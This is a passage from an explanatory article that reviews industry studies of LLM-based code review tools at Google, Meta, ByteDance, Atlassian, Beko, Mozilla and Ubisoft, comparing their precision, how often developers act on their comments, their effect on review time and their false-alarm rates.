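As an invented example, suppose a tool at the online shop produces 200 possible comments a month, 60 of which identify real bugs, and that developers check comments in proportion to how often the tool is right. If 30% of the comments are correct, they check 30% of them.

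| Confidence required | Comments shown | Real bugs among them | Precision | Bugs fixed if developers check everything | Bugs fixed if attention follows precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 48 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 20 | 16 |

The lowest threshold would be best if developers had unlimited patience. When trust matters, the middle threshold is best, even though it hides 12 real bugs. The strictest threshold leads to the fewest fixes in both cases because it hides 40 of the 60 bugs.

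At Google, lowering the precision target for suggested edits from 70% to 50% didn't reduce the acceptance rate, so developers don't seem to have lost trust in the suggestions over that range. But they can judge a suggested edit in a few seconds, while checking a claim about a subtle bug may take half an hour, so they would probably tolerate fewer false alarms about such bugs.

### How often do developers act on a comment?

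Two more studies used general models with little or no special training. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied three software projects at the appliance maker Beko, where a GPT-4 tool commented on every pull request. *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (2024) tested RevMate, which suggested comments to human reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. The reviewers decided whether to use them. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) later published this study in a journal as *Impact of an LLM-based Review Assistant in Practice*.

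| Tool | What counts as acting on a comment | Rate for the tool | Rate for human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter | The author's change fixed the problem, estimated partly by hand | About 40% | – |
| BitsAI-CR, Go code | The author later changed any of the lines it flagged | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| RovoDev | The comment led to a code change in a later commit | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Beko's tool | The author labelled the comment "resolved" | 73.8% | – |
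| RevMate | The reviewer accepted the suggestion | 8.1% at Mozilla, 7.2% at Ubisoft | – |

These rates aren't comparable, because each company counted something different. Beko's is the highest and probably the least reliable. Developers there had to label every comment before they could merge, and "resolved" was an easy choice. They chose it for about 1,040 comments, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits made after a review comment from the tool or a person. One commit can deal with several comments, but an average of more than six seems unlikely. The researchers mention that some developers may have used the wrong label.

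Checking whether the code changed is better, but the author may have changed it for another reason. Vijayvergiya and colleagues found that AutoCommenter's complaint no longer applied to the merged code in half of the cases they analysed. They read 40 of these cases, and the author had actually fixed the problem in 80%, which gives the estimate of 40%. Automatic counts at other companies may be too high for the same reason. A useful baseline would be how often authors rewrite lines that nobody commented on.

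Comparisons with human comments in the same company are more informative. At Atlassian, the share of RovoDev's comments that led to code changes came within six percentage points of the share for human reviewers' comments. But human reviewers also ask questions and explain things, which needn't lead to a change, while RovoDev's classifier was trained to keep comments that do. The similar rates therefore don't mean the comments were equally valuable.

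Reviewers rejected more than nine out of ten of the comments RevMate generated. The comments they accepted led to revisions about as often as human comments did (74% against 73%), so only 5% to 6% of RevMate's comments were both accepted and followed by a revision.

The 53% rate for OpenAI's automated reviewer on human-written pull requests is promising, but without a comparable rate for human reviewers at OpenAI, it is hard to tell how much the tool's ability to search the project and run code helped.

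### Does review get faster?

In July 2023, Google switched on AutoCommenter for a randomly chosen half of its developers. The tool did not significantly change how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds they needed. Developers wrote code slightly faster with it, perhaps because they looked up guidelines less often. The tool commented on only about 4% of changed files, so any effect on review time would probably have been small.

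Meta's experience was worse at first. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that, much like Google's, turns reviewers' comments into suggested patches. In two randomised trials in late 2024, they compared GPT-4o patches with no AI patches.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Reviewers see the patches | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
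|---|---|---|
| Time that reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% | +1.2% (not significant) |
| Time that the change spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% (not significant) |
| Total time until the review closed | +3.0% (not significant) | +0.3% (not significant) |

Reviewers had felt responsible for checking the patches generated from their comments. Hiding the patches from reviewers removed most of the delay, and authors still applied about the same share of them. But this version didn't save any measurable time either.

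Google's tool got better results when it showed suggested edits to reviewers. Frömmgen and colleagues expect it to save hundreds of thousands of working hours a year, based on how many edits code authors apply. They don't report whether reviewers spend longer on each change, which is the problem Meta found.

Meta then replaced GPT-4o with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that it had fine-tuned on 64,000 pairs of comments and patches. Code authors applied patches for 19.75% of the comments that asked for a code change, up from about 10.5% with GPT-4o. Maddila and colleagues gave the new model to everyone at once, so this comparison has no control group, but an increase that large is unlikely to be a coincidence. Test results can still be far from results in practice, as the same model exactly matched the author's revision on 68% of 206 hand-picked examples.

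At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an automated review tool. The time rose in two projects and fell by half in the third. The tool may have slowed developers down, since it left 3.65 comments per pull request in projects where human reviewers had averaged 0.31. But the study can't establish this, because it had no control group and much of its data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

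By contrast, Atlassian, which makes RovoDev, reports that its median pull request closed 30.8% faster with the tool and that human reviewers wrote 35.6% fewer comments. Reviewers may have commented less because they had less to point out, or because they read the code less carefully. One Beko developer worried that reviewers might read less carefully because they assumed the bot would have reported any other problem. At Beko, the number of human comments hardly changed.

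### Trivial comments, missing context and false alarms

Trivial comments are still common. Of 137 ByteDance developers surveyed, 12% complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 11% about incorrect ones. A fifth of BitsAI-CR's comments are about unexplained numbers in the code, and developers change the code after only 19% of those. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, reviewers accepted suggestions about restructuring code more often than suggestions about what the code does.

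But the comments now cover much more than the blank lines and spaces in DeepCodeReviewer's sample output. Vijayvergiya and colleagues judged that traditional static analysis couldn't check 33 of the 50 guidelines that AutoCommenter cited most often. BitsAI-CR comments most often on code that might use a missing value, as in the shop's `None` crash, and developers act on 28% of these comments.

Missing context is still a problem, though a smaller one. AutoCommenter could process about 200 lines of code, while RovoDev also receives the description of the change and the task behind it. Atlassian's developers still report wrong or unhelpful comments when RovoDev lacks background information. Developers at Beko complained about suggestions outside the scope of their task. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts read reviews of ten pieces of code and found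 that some contained wrong variable types and others were irrelevant or too long.

False alarms have become less frequent, at least where a company works on them for months. In DeepCodeReviewer's test, most of its comments counted as false alarms, although the test marked a comment wrong if the human reviewer hadn't written it about that code. ByteDance's staff checked samples of BitsAI-CR's comments every week, and precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75% in 18 weeks. One Beko developer still wrote of GPT-4's reviews, "Sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all."

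ByteDance's tests suggest that its improvement did not come mainly from a stronger general model. The table shows results before the filter in step 3. The last two rows use the same base model and the same amount of training data.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 10.1% | 21.9% |
| Doubao-Pro, no fine-tuning | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Doubao-Pro, fine-tuned on a random sample of human reviews | 16.8% | 31.6% |
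| Doubao-Pro, fine-tuned on examples chosen to fit the review rules | 57.0% | 45.5% |

Choosing the training examples by rule more than tripled precision. The comparison favours the model trained on those examples, because Sun and colleagues built the test from the same rules, and an untrained model might have found real problems that no rule covered. Still, training even a large model to imitate a random sample of reviewers gave poor results, which fits the earlier evidence about noisy review data.

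Developers' opinions are mostly positive but mild. Three-quarters of the ByteDance developers surveyed found the reviews valuable, and just under half of users were still using the tool after eight weeks. At Beko, 14 of 22 respondents saw a minor improvement in code quality. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking the model questions as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

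### Bugs that reach users

All of these results cover only what happens before code is merged, so they can't show whether fewer bugs reach users. Suppose a tool tells the shop's developer to check that `total` isn't missing before she compares it with the minimum for free delivery. She adds the check, and the comment counts as a success. But `total` is never missing, and orders of exactly 50 euros still don't ship free. A correct warning can also count as a failure if the developer dismisses it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the revision dealt with the reviewer's concern, but even a good answer wouldn't show whether the concern mattered.

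A better study would randomly assign changes to review with or without the tool, then count the serious bugs traced to each group over the following months. It would have to be large, because most changes don't cause a serious bug. If 2% of changes caused one, and the tool prevented one in ten of those bugs, researchers would need about 73,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Beko study had only 4,335 pull requests. Google, where developers review tens of thousands of changes a day, could collect enough within a couple of weeks, although tracing bugs to the changes that caused them would take much longer.
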